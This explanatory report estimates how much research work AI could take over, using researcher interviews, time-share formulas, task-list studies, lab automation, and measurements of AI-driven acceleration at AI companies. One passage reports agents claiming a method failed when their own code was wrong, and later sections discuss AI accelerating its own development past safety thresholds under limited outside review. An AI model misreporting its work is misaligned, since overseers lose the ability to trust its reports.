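Owen did not measure hours, but the participants' accounts roughly indicate which tasks take the most time. All eight described engineering and debugging as important and potentially very time-consuming. Six stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses matter a great deal, though they spent little time on those tasks alone. One explained that a badly chosen topic undermines the whole project. So, as with professors, the share of time spent on an activity is a poor guide to how much the result depends on it.

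Career stage also changes how people divide their time, as it does in biology. The more senior participants spent less time on engineering because they managed people who did it. One participant said that most AI jobs combine research and engineering whatever their title, and that people who don't do the engineering almost always manage those who do.

For AI researchers, the equivalent of laboratory work is running experiments on computers. This is hardly a separate task for people working at small scale, but two participants described much more work. One kept a spreadsheet of training jobs by hand and consulted the scheduling software's documentation to submit them. The other called monitoring training runs "babysitting" and said it was very labour-intensive.

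Training an AI model, like growing cells, takes much longer than the work it needs from a person. Suppose a training run lasts ten days and a researcher checks it three times a day for 20 minutes. She spends ten hours monitoring it, while the computers run for 240. She can do other things between checks, and she can check from home. She can also have a program do the monitoring, whereas automating the feeding of cells takes a robot.

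AI still depends on physical work by the technicians who install and repair the computers and the engineers who design and manufacture the chips. Owen left chip design out of his definition of AI R&D, so the near absence of bench work applies to people who develop models, not to everyone whose work improves AI.

AI researchers' time is also hard to record because their tasks overlap. In one afternoon, a researcher writing code to test an idea may find a bug or an unexpected result, form a hypothesis about the cause and run a smaller experiment to check it. Sometimes the unexpected result turns out to be important for the original question. In a time diary with one label per hour, the afternoon would appear as four hours of debugging and no thinking.

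### Could agents do half of the work?

Owen also showed the participants two tests for AI agents, systems that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. In the first, an agent receives a language model and its code and has to replace attention, the calculation that relates each word in a text to the others, with sparse attention, a version that needs less computation. It then trains the altered model further and measures its performance. In the second, the agent has to fix an error that occurs when simultaneous operations interfere with each other in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips.

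| | Carrying out a well-defined experiment | Debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who expected a significant speed-up | 5 | 6 |
| Participants who expected little effect | 3 | 2 |
| Highest estimate | 60% of working time | 70% of time spent coding |

Six participants expected at least one of the two abilities to have a substantial effect. Some of their descriptions implied that agents could take over half or more of their current hours, which led to the suggestion that passing such tests would automate about half of AI researchers' work.

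The two highest estimates, 60 and 70 percent, are shares of different things. The researcher who gave 60 percent meant all of their time, and had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention, so the test happened to match their job closely. The 70 percent is a share of coding time, under a broad definition that counts everything after the code first fails as debugging. At that rate, debugging takes 35 percent of the week if coding takes half of it, and would take half only if coding took 71 percent. The two figures can't be added, because implementing an experiment includes debugging it.

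Eight people are too few to show what AI researchers in general think. Even if they were a random sample, five out of eight would be consistent with anything from about a quarter to nine-tenths of all researchers. Owen found them through publications, professional contacts and referrals, not by random sampling, and calls the estimates approximate and speculative.

At the other extreme, one participant thought that an agent able to run well-defined experiments would save hours or days in a project lasting months. Saving three days in a 60-day project would be 5 percent. This participant considered the sparse attention test too simple to represent real research code, and thought the hard bugs were those that give wrong results without an error message. Others agreed that such bugs are harder but thought help with the easier ones would still be valuable.

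The two participants most pessimistic about automation over the following five years also doubted that passing the tests would make much difference, so their pessimism does not depend on expecting AI to improve slowly. They disagree with the other six about what AI research mostly consists of, and better records of how researchers spend their time could help resolve that disagreement.

Reliability was another concern, because an agent may report that a method failed when the real problem was a mistake in the agent's code. A researcher who can't tell the difference has to check. If agents do tasks that used to take 25 hours of a 50-hour week, and checking their work takes 10 hours, the researcher saves 15 hours, or 30 percent of the week, rather than half.

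One participant expected AI assistants that work alongside a person to raise productivity by at most 20 to 50 percent, and called even that optimistic. Those gains would let a researcher do the same work in 17 to 33 percent less time, so the upper end is close to the 30 percent saving that remains after checking. The same participant thought that AI able to replace labour, rather than complement it, could lead to a sudden acceleration.

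Some knowledge that agents would need is also missing from published research. One participant mostly dealt with problems in large computing clusters, which papers rarely describe. Another had worked out the undocumented design of chips to write faster code for them. Three participants expected the cost of computing to be an obstacle, since laboratories might prefer to use spare capacity for experiments rather than agents.

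Two participants thought that researchers need to know the details of an implementation even if an agent can write it correctly. One argued that writing new code yourself, and keeping track of each decision, is part of understanding what you are testing. If so, some hours that look like routine programming are also spent thinking, and a researcher who gives them up may have worse ideas later. The argument is strongest for original experiments and weaker for an engineer running the twentieth variation of a known method.

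The interviews describe AI research as it was in 2024. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so researchers today probably spend less time writing code and more time checking it than the participants did. Owen proposed recording researchers' screens to measure how much of their week goes to activities such as debugging or watching a training run. Recordings would be less useful for deciding whether people need to write their own code, because that depends on what they learn by writing it.

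## What fraction of research hours AI could take over

The absorbable fraction is the share of research hours that AI systems without hands or legal authority could take over. It assumes that AI does every such task as well as a competent researcher, so it is a ceiling and not a description of current systems. The formula is

f = Σ s<sub>i</sub>a<sub>i</sub>,

where s<sub>i</sub> is the share of research hours that goes to activity i, and a<sub>i</sub>, between 0 and 1, is the part of that activity that needs neither hands nor legal authority. Take a researcher who spends 60 percent of her hours on experiments and 40 percent on writing. If AI could absorb a quarter of the experimental hours and nine-tenths of the writing, her absorbable fraction is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.51.

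Time surveys supply the share of hours spent on each activity, but they contain errors of memory and classification. Nobody has measured the coefficients, meaning the fraction of each activity that AI could take over, so whoever makes the estimate has to choose them. The choice depends on how strictly they judge whether a task needs a person. Someone has to be in the room to put a dish under a microscope, but anyone with the image file can interpret it, so giving all microscopy a coefficient of zero would leave out the interpretation.

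Thinking during bench work causes the opposite error. If a biologist calculates her next dilution while she pipettes, AI could do the calculation, but she would still spend the same time at the bench. The coefficient should therefore count only the hours AI would free, which can be fewer than the hours that include thinking.

### A worked example

The shares of time for PIs on federally funded projects come from the FDP's 2012 survey. The coefficients below are assumptions, chosen to give one cautious and one generous estimate.

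| Activity | Share of federal research time | Cautious coefficient | Points absorbed | Generous coefficient | Points absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active research | 57.7% | 0.4 | 23.1 | 0.8 | 46.2 |
| Proposal preparation | 15.4% | 0.7 | 10.8 | 0.95 | 14.6 |
| Report preparation | 7.6% | 0.8 | 6.1 | 0.95 | 7.2 |
| Pre-award administration | 5.7% | 0.5 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Post-award administration | 13.6% | 0.3 | 4.1 | 0.7 | 9.5 |
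| Total | 100% | | 47 | | 82 |

Reports get high coefficients because they mostly describe work the group has already recorded. Post-award administration gets low ones because it includes hiring, spending and safety monitoring, which require authority or physical presence.

The two estimates differ by 35 percentage points. About two-thirds of that gap (23 points) comes from the coefficient for active research, a category the FDP never split into thinking and bench work. Raising that coefficient by 0.1 adds almost six points to the total, while raising the one for post-award administration from 0.3 to 0.7 adds five.

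Other evidence narrows the range a little. PIs in the survey spent about half their working week on research. If all of that research divides as the federal part does, active research takes about 29 percent of the week. PIs probably spend no more than 10 percent of the week at the bench, which is at most about a third of their active research. If only bench work required the PI in person, the coefficient would be 0.65 or higher. A value of 0.4 makes sense for a PI only if another quarter of active research requires the PI in person, for instance to supervise students or give talks.

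The administrative coefficients may be too high. Together, they imply that AI could take over 56 percent of the time spent on requirements in the cautious case and 85 percent in the generous one, but PIs expected skilled human help to save a median of 27 percent. Schneider and colleagues found that even the groups with the heaviest administrative loads expected to save only about 40 percent on average. Using 27 percent for all four kinds of requirements lowers the overall estimate from 47 to 35 percent in the cautious case and from 82 to 58 percent in the generous one.

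The PIs' figure is probably too low for AI, because they were imagining an assistant who handles budgets and forms, not one who can draft the scientific part of a proposal. Still, it suggests that handing over work that looks easy to delegate may save less time than expected. A PI who delegates a progress report, for example, has to explain what happened in the project and then correct the draft.

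The formula leaves out the time people spend briefing and checking AI. If they spend c hours on this for each hour of work AI takes over, they save only f(1 − c) of their research hours. With c at 0.4, or ten hours of briefing and checking for 25 hours of delegated work, the saving is 28 percent in the cautious case and 49 percent in the generous one.

### From the PI to the laboratory

An estimate of this fraction based on PIs alone is too high for most experimental groups, because PIs supply a small part of a laboratory's research hours and do little of its bench work. In a biology laboratory with one PI, two postdocs, four PhD students and a technician, the PI might spend 25 hours a week on research, the postdocs and students 45 hours each and the technician 40.

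For the PI, the table below uses the FDP-based estimates of 47 and 82 percent. For everyone else, it uses the bench shares estimated earlier. The cautious case takes the high end of each range for bench work and has AI absorbing 60 percent of the hours away from the bench. The generous case takes the low end and has AI absorbing 90 percent.

| Role | Research hours a week | Bench share | Absorbable hours, cautious | Absorbable hours, generous |
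|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI | 25 | In the FDP estimate | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Two postdocs | 90 | 20–40% | 32.4 | 64.8 |
| Four PhD students | 180 | 25–60% | 43.2 | 121.5 |
| Technician | 40 | 50–90% | 2.4 | 18.0 |
| Laboratory | 335 | 25–54% | 89.7 | 224.8 |

AI could take over 27 to 67 percent of the laboratory's hours, compared with 47 to 82 percent of the PI's. Changing only the bench shares raises the laboratory's low estimate from 27 to 44 percent, and changing only the coefficients for what AI can do raises it to 41 percent. Better data on who works at the bench would therefore help about as much as better judgement about what AI can do. The four students account for 58 percent of the gap between the laboratory's low and high estimates, and their bench share is a guess.

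If the same eight people did no bench work, as in a computational group, the range would be 59 to 89 percent.

The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Life, physical, and social science occupations* offers a rough outside check on physical presence. It reports that in 2025 workers in these occupations stood for 39.3 percent of the workday, and that employers routinely allowed 13.7 percent of them to telework. The standing figure is close to the middle of the laboratory's range for bench work, 25 to 54 percent, but this is partly coincidence, because people sit at microscopes and stand at whiteboards, and the group includes economists and historians as well as chemists. The telework figure describes what employers allow, which may have little to do with whether the work needs a laboratory.

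### The hours that people disagree about

Supervision is probably the largest disputed item for PIs. If it takes up a third of a PI's active research time, counting it as work AI could take over adds 19 percentage points to the PI's total. AI could answer a student's question about a statistical test at any hour. But supervision also trains the student, and some of that training comes from doing the work AI would take over. Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automating the Practice of Science* that reviewing the literature helps young scientists build their conceptual frameworks, so relying heavily on language models to do it could weaken their training.

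Some management tasks, such as hiring, evaluating staff and sponsoring visas, also require authority. The amount of supervision depends on how many people are supervised. If AI did most of the students' data analysis, a laboratory might take on fewer students, and the PI's supervision hours would fall without AI supervising anyone. The formula doesn't account for this because it keeps the number of people fixed.

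Much of tacit skill, the kind that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words, is knowing what to do with one's hands, and AI can sometimes supply that knowledge. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, describe how one of them repaired household plumbing by showing photographs to the language model Claude and following its advice. A new student could likewise photograph a failed gel, get a diagnosis and try again. She would spend the same hours at the bench, but a postdoc would not have to stand beside her. She might, however, learn to follow instructions without understanding them, and so not notice when the advice is wrong.

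Judging results requires no manual work and no signature, so by definition it counts as absorbable, though many scientists would object. Musslick and colleagues list four things that make a scientific task hard to automate: poor or scattered inputs, heavy computation, complex hardware, and goals that people can't state precisely. Only the hardware concerns manual work, so the other three are reasons to choose lower coefficients for cognitive work.

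Their argument about goals is the most persuasive of these. Scientists choose between models partly by taste, and they disagree about which ideas are novel or important, which makes it hard to train a machine to do the same or to tell whether it has succeeded. Musslick and colleagues also cite Alexander Fleming, who found penicillin after keeping a contaminated dish he might have thrown away. But disagreement among scientists doesn't mean that only people can make these judgements, and a system that examined every discarded dish might catch more such accidents than people do.

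The argument about computation is weaker. Musslick and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that finding the true theory in cognitive science may be intractable even with unlimited data. If so, it is intractable for people too, so the result doesn't help decide whether people or AI should spend the hours.

They also raise the "paradox of automation", the idea that the better an automated system works, the more the remaining human contributions matter. A PI who spends two hours a week deciding which of an AI system's results to believe may be doing the most important work in the laboratory. The paradox is therefore consistent with AI taking over a large fraction of research hours, but that fraction doesn't measure how much the remaining human work matters.

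On approvals, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga distinguish between who may perform a task and what tools that person may use. Most rules restrict only who may perform it. They call the result a "thin chokepoint" because, in licensed occupations, regulation blocks AI from helping with only a few tasks, such as the final sign-off, a physical procedure or the exercise of legal authority. They are unsure of the share of blocked tasks, which the language models they used as raters put anywhere from 11 to 44 percent across 18 occupations.

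AI could draft an ethics application, a chemical inventory or a biosafety protocol, but a person would have to read it carefully enough to take responsibility for approving it. If a protocol takes ten hours to write and an hour to read properly, AI could save at most 90 percent of the time. Some safety duties also need someone on site, such as laboratory inspections, which involve looking inside cupboards.

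AI could make meetings that exist only to coordinate people unnecessary, rather than take them over. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, notes that AI systems might not need to write memos summarising their findings if they have other ways to communicate with each other. Weekly meetings at which people report what they did could become unnecessary for the same reason. But if people still choose the group's direction, they will still have to meet to agree on it, and they may need more meetings if AI gives them more results to discuss.

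### Estimates from lists of tasks

Economists usually use lists of job tasks, instead of time surveys, to estimate how much work AI could do. The standard source is O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that describes about 1,000 occupations. Economists label each task by whether AI could do it, then report the share that it could.

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett use the task list for medical scientists to argue that most of a researcher's tasks cannot be done by reasoning alone. They judged that abstract reasoning, including writing and coding, was enough for only 6 of the 14 tasks, and for only one of the five most important. Handling toxic materials safely, preparing tissue samples and operating electron microscopes need more than reasoning. They also had the language model GPT-4.5 label the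 tasks of 12 research occupations, and concluded that much of research involves physical manipulation and long, complicated projects that require coordination with other people.

Six of 14 tasks is 43 percent, or 40 percent when the tasks are weighted by O\*NET's importance scores. Both figures are near the cautious estimate for PIs, but they measure something different. Erdil and Barnett asked whether reasoning alone is enough, while the absorbable fraction covers everything a person can do through a computer, including operating software and managing a project for months. The eight tasks they rejected include planning and directing studies, developing research methods, studying physiological processes and investigating the causes of disease, which all involve a lot of work away from the bench. If half of the work in these four tasks were absorbable, the share would rise to 8 of 14, or 57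 percent, and if all of it were, to 71 percent.

AI might also be unable to do every part of some of the six accepted tasks. Erdil and Barnett accepted teaching laboratory procedures to technicians, which often means demonstrating the procedures, and standardising drug dosages, which a person may have to approve.

A task list also doesn't show how many hours each task takes. A medical scientist might spend two hours a month standardising dosages and fifty preparing samples, but each counts as one task. Importance scores don't solve this, because the most important task on the list can be following safety procedures, which can take a few minutes a day.

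Another problem is that some tasks combine several activities. O\*NET lists "Prepare and analyze organ, tissue, and cell samples" as one task, although the preparation needs hands and the analysis may not. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga deal with this by splitting the tasks into smaller activities, which gives 23,850 combinations of task and activity across 923 occupations. Three language models separately rated each combination for the level of thinking it demands, its physical requirements and the rules that restrict it. Where the ratings differed, each model received the others' reasoning and rated the combination again.

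By this method, 40.2 percent of American working time goes to tasks that clear all three barriers. Another 19.6 percent goes to tasks that face professional standards, laws or the requirement that a human take moral responsibility. The 40.2 percent figure rests on a much weaker test than the cautious estimate, so the two aren't directly comparable. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga asked whether AI could cut the time a worker spends on a task by at least half. If AI exactly halved the time spent on every qualifying task, it would save about 20 percent of working time.

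Their test is stricter in another respect. They cap AI's thinking at "contextual judgment", which excludes expert synthesis and the creation of new knowledge, the levels at which much research is done. Even so, 84 percent of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations clear both the thinking and the physical barriers. That group is the closest comparison for software and AI research, though most of its members are not researchers.

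Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga found that language models tend to rate tasks as harder when they belong to prestigious occupations, so they had to warn the models that a professor entering grades is doing simple data entry. Erdil and Barnett's raters may have had the same bias when labelling scientists' work.

Economy-wide figures also vary with the method. For Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, a language model labelled 34 percent of all O\*NET tasks as possible to do remotely, but only 13 percent of occupations had all five of their top tasks labelled remote. An earlier study from the pandemic, by the economists Dingel and Neiman, used workers' answers about their jobs and found that people could do 37 percent of American jobs entirely from home. Epoch AI suggests that this study accepted a lower standard of remote work, such as a doctor seeing patients by video.

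Remote tasks are unevenly spread across occupations. If each task had a 34 percent chance of being remote regardless of occupation, all five would be remote in only 0.5 percent of occupations, rather than 13 percent. Averages for the whole economy are therefore a poor guide to any particular job, especially one that combines laboratory and desk work.

For AI research, the Labor Department's list is too vague to use. The closest occupation is computer and information research scientist, and its first task, analysing problems and developing solutions involving hardware and software, could describe almost everything such a person does. Denain, Kwon and Ho therefore wrote their own list of more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. They call the ratings quite subjective. Turning the ratings into a fraction of hours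 would require knowing how long each task takes.

### Replies to Epoch AI

Erdil and Barnett's broader claim is that AI will automate a wide range of ordinary jobs before it can fully take over research. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts much of their reasoning but argues that AI research could be an exception and be automated early. AI researchers are expensive, so replacing them would save money. Their work is less regulated than many other jobs, and AI companies understand it well and have records of it to train on. Mistakes also do less harm in research than in surgery, because a project can survive many bad ideas if one is very good.

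Most of these arguments concern when companies will automate research, not how much of it AI could do. The exception is the argument about mistakes, which supports higher coefficients for generating ideas and running computer experiments. It gives less support where experiments are slow, because a group that needs three weeks of cell culture to test each idea can't try twenty bad ones overnight, as a programmer can.

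A commenter on the same reply objected that Erdil and Barnett treat tasks as either automated or not and mostly neglect people and AI working together. The criticism is fair for a list that gives sample preparation and analysis a single "no". Fractional coefficients avoid this problem, but someone still has to choose their values.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a commenter raised another objection, arguing that human limits are themselves bottlenecks in research. People can do only a few hours of hard intellectual work a day, can keep only a few things in mind at once and take decades to train. If so, counting an AI's hour as equal to a researcher's understates the change, because the AI could keep going. This affects how much research gets done more than how many human hours AI could take over.

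One of the article's authors replied that he expects AI eventually to match or surpass people at virtually all tasks. So both sides expect the share of research hours AI could take over to approach 100 percent in the long run, but they disagree about what happens before AI can do physical work. Early evidence on how AI capabilities spread slightly favours Erdil and Barnett's view that automation will be broad. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had workers evaluate AI on more than 3,000 text-based tasks and found little sign of sudden surges in capability confined to small groups of tasks. But their evidence is preliminary, and text-based tasks exclude bench work.

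### Robots and remote laboratories

The estimates so far count all bench work as work that AI can't do. That is too strict if software can run a robot or order an experiment from another company.

In some fields, research hours have already moved from bench work to cognitive work without robots. Musslick and colleagues describe how behavioural scientists began recruiting and testing people online, especially during the pandemic. Experiments that once needed an assistant in a room can now run on a web page. Weather stations and wearable glucose monitors have caused a similar shift in other kinds of data collection.

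Biology and chemistry are harder to automate. In a rough division reported by the trade publication R&D World in 2026, Ashu Singhal, co-founder of the laboratory software company Benchling, said about a third of experiments are repetitive, well-defined work that is worth automating fully in-house. Another third make sense to send to a contract research organisation, a company that runs experiments for others. The last third are one-off experiments that may never repay the cost of automation.

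Suppose these thirds also apply to hours at the bench. Automating the repetitive third would raise the share of hours the laboratory could hand over from 27 to 45 percent in the cautious case, which has more bench work to automate, and from 67 to 75 percent in the generous one. Contracting out the second third as well would raise the laboratory's figures to 63 and 84 percent. But the contractor's technicians would then do much of that work, so science as a whole would not save those hours unless the contractor used robots.

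Those figures are probably too high. Singhal's informal estimate divides experiments, not hours, into thirds, and a one-off experiment may take more hands-on time than a routine one. Automation also creates work. Singhal says that even with good equipment or a good contractor, sending the right inputs and processing what comes back takes a lot of effort. Much of that is computer work, which AI might also take over, but people still have to load samples and repair the machines.

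Benchling's AI system currently designs a method and drafts a notebook entry, stops while a person does the experiment, and resumes when the data arrive. The company also lets scientists send runs to automated equipment or order them from contractors. In a survey by the Pistoia Alliance, a non-profit organisation, 54 percent of life science professionals said that AI was helping teams that work on regulatory submissions and reports. Only 1 percent said it had value in the wet lab, where scientists handle liquids and living samples. These answers may reflect what companies have bought as much as what robots can do.

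Robot makers are more optimistic. The chief executive of Medra, a robotics company, says its systems can operate more than 75 percent of the instruments that scientists already use. Even if that is right, the share of bench work that robots could do may be smaller, because an experiment can require several instruments. If each experiment used four, and a robot had an independent 75 percent chance of being able to operate each one, it could operate all four in only 32 percent of experiments. Someone may also have to carry samples between the instruments.

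Robots have run complete cycles of research, though only on narrow problems. Adam, a "robot scientist", worked out the functions of yeast genes. Its successor Eve, which searched for drugs, found that triclosan, an ingredient in toothpaste, may help against malaria. A-Lab proposes and makes new inorganic powders. Musslick and colleagues caution that people set the range of possible experiments in advance in all such systems. The equipment often costs millions of dollars and rarely transfers between fields. Materials scientists, for example, have been able to adapt relatively little of what drug researchers use.

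Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga expect robots to take over handling within 3 to 5 years in engineered workspaces, where objects are in predictable places, and within 7 to 15 years in variable surroundings. An automated line that repeats the same test on thousands of samples is an engineered workspace, while a shared bench where a student improvises an experiment is variable. These forecasts draw on warehouses, farms and self-driving cars, so they are a loose guide to laboratories, where a mistake of a few microlitres can ruin a result.

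## How much research work AI does so far

The share of research work that AI could absorb is an upper limit on what it does today, and nobody has directly measured how many research hours it actually takes over. Most of the partial measurements come from companies that sell AI, which can examine their own staff's records and see what scientists elsewhere ask the companies' models to do.

### Inside AI companies

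In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale proposed by Epoch AI, from 0 for no AI to 5 for no human involvement. At level 4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads" the work, Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August about 26 percent of the company's AI R&D was at that level, up from under 1 percent in February.

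IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its own AI development. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. More than 90 percent of the work reached at least the level at which Claude collaborates with a person, and none reached level 5. Claude led 26 percent of the work, so for roughly two-thirds it was a collaborator and a person was still in charge.

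The obvious weakness is that Claude rated itself. The records could also bias the result, because they cover work done with AI in detail but miss an idea someone has on the way home. The task list comes from July 2026, so it may include work that nobody would have bothered to do before AI made it easy.

The index doesn't measure the time staff spend supervising those tasks or the time they presumably save on the collaborative ones, so the 26 percent is also not a share of hours saved.

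OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

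That rate covers only completed tasks. If agents attempt 100 tasks, complete 60, and need help with 55 percent of those 60, they finish 27 alone. An intern who needs help with half of her tasks can still save her supervisor a lot of time, but the supervisor has to be available and notice when she needs help.

### Whether models improve faster

Anthropic separately estimates how much AI speeds up the improvement of its models. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety document published with that model in April 2026, put the effect "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of the pace, with gains mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. Later estimates were higher.

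| Date (2026) | Document | Estimated pace compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| April | System card, Claude Mythos Preview | "Well short" of double |
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Less than double |
| August | Private version of the same report | Just below double |
| September | System card, Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times, no sustained doubling |
| Autumn | System card, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
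| November | METR's outside assessment | About 1.9 times |

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, read the public and private versions of the August report. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that, in the private version, Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the report's indicators implied 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

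Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a threshold, so the company has a reason to report a figure below two. As a seller of AI, it also has a reason to report a high one. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

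For its own assessment, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic combines a model's test scores into a single number, using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 that number has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

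METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace rose to 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times (80 percent of the 0.9 increase is 0.72). If the pace rose to 1.4 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.3 times.

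METR says these figures could be too high because the index relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and because progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can do little to settle the matter, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much," and that revealing the causes could help other companies go faster.

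Anthropic's employees gave much larger numbers. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those who used the best internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier. Taken literally, this means they could finish what used to be a 45-hour week in under four hours. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain does not equal the company's. In May, METR (2026) had raised similar objections to an earlier Anthropic staff survey, citing its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

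### From lines of code to research

Code output is easier to measure than research output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what this means for a researcher's total output (Kwa, 2026). His conclusions are his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree with them.

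He treats research as a combination of code and everything else, such as planning, reading and talking to colleagues. In the simplest version,

Y = C<sup>β</sup>O<sup>1−β</sup>,

where Y is research output, C is code, O is everything else and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If C grows eightfold and O stays the same, output grows by a factor of 8<sup>β</sup>. With β at a half, that is 2.83. A researcher who wanted only to match her old output could do so in 35 percent of the time.

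Kwa then found that the answer barely depends on how easily code and other work can substitute for each other, because eight times as much code can come about in different ways.

| Code and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to substitute | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| Intermediate | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
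| Easy to substitute | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

When other work is the bottleneck, researchers spend less time coding, so AI must have sped up coding enormously for them to produce eight times as much code. When code can replace other work, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a smaller speed-up per hour is enough. The two effects almost cancel out.

The result depends far more on β. Kwa chose a half because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, and he is very unsure of it. If researchers used to spend a quarter of their time coding, the factor is 1.68, and it reaches 2 only if they spent at least a third. Researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 said engineering and debugging took much of their time, but nobody has measured the share.

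Counting lines also overstates what AI has added. In an early 2025 METR trial, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.83, which Kwa calls "sketchy", cuts the eightfold increase in code to 4.4 times and the gain in output to about 2.1 times. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. Anthropic's code per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level between late 2025 and mid-2026, when AI was already writing most of it.

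Kwa's colleagues use AI to produce tools they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of how the tasks in a project depend on one another. AI may speed up such work more than twentyfold, but Kwa thinks the code could be worth only 5 to 20 percent as much as ordinary code. People may also write more code because they now enjoy it. Allowing for these problems, he estimates a factor of about 2.5 from coding agents alone.

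Kwa's estimate is higher than the figure of roughly 1.7 for the pace of model development. The two are compatible because Kwa's estimate covers only what a researcher produces, and progress also depends on the computers that run the experiments.

### Developers outside the AI companies

Studies of ordinary software developers also find more activity. He and colleagues (2026) report that pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) per developer reached 2.09 times the baseline. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match. Where coding activity rose by 180 percent, each release therefore took about twice as much activity as before.

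One reason for the gap is that people have to review the code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more. The number of pull requests is therefore a poor measure of the hours AI saves, because each one also takes a reviewer's time.

The best way to measure the hours AI saves is to let developers use it on a random selection of tasks and forbid it on the rest. METR ran this experiment in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers. The developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20 percent. The tools have since improved a great deal, and Kwa attributes part of the slowdown to the developers' inexperience with them.

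The experiment has also become harder to repeat. METR (2026) explains that developers hold back some work from such studies because they expect AI to speed it up, so the tasks left in the experiment are the ones where AI helps least. Many developers also run several agents at once. If three agents work on three tasks for an hour, it is unclear how many minutes to count toward each.

In a survey published in May 2026, technical workers reported a median threefold increase in speed from AI but only a 1.4-fold to twofold increase in the value of their work (METR, 2026). They estimated the increase in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and twofold for March 2026. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of these numbers, and the earlier trial is a strong reason. Still, the gap between speed and value is plausible, because people use AI most on tasks that weren't worth doing before.

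### Agents on open-ended research

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a whole research project in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of unpublished papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training.

The agents did all of the engineering in both projects, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. When the researchers repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar. Owen's interviewees had likewise expected engineering to be easier to automate than planning and interpretation. Two projects are too few to show how often agents fail, and authors may be harsh judges of other answers to their own research questions. But a laboratory that had relied on these agents would have saved engineering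 hours and then had to redo the planning and interpretation.

### What scientists ask AI to do

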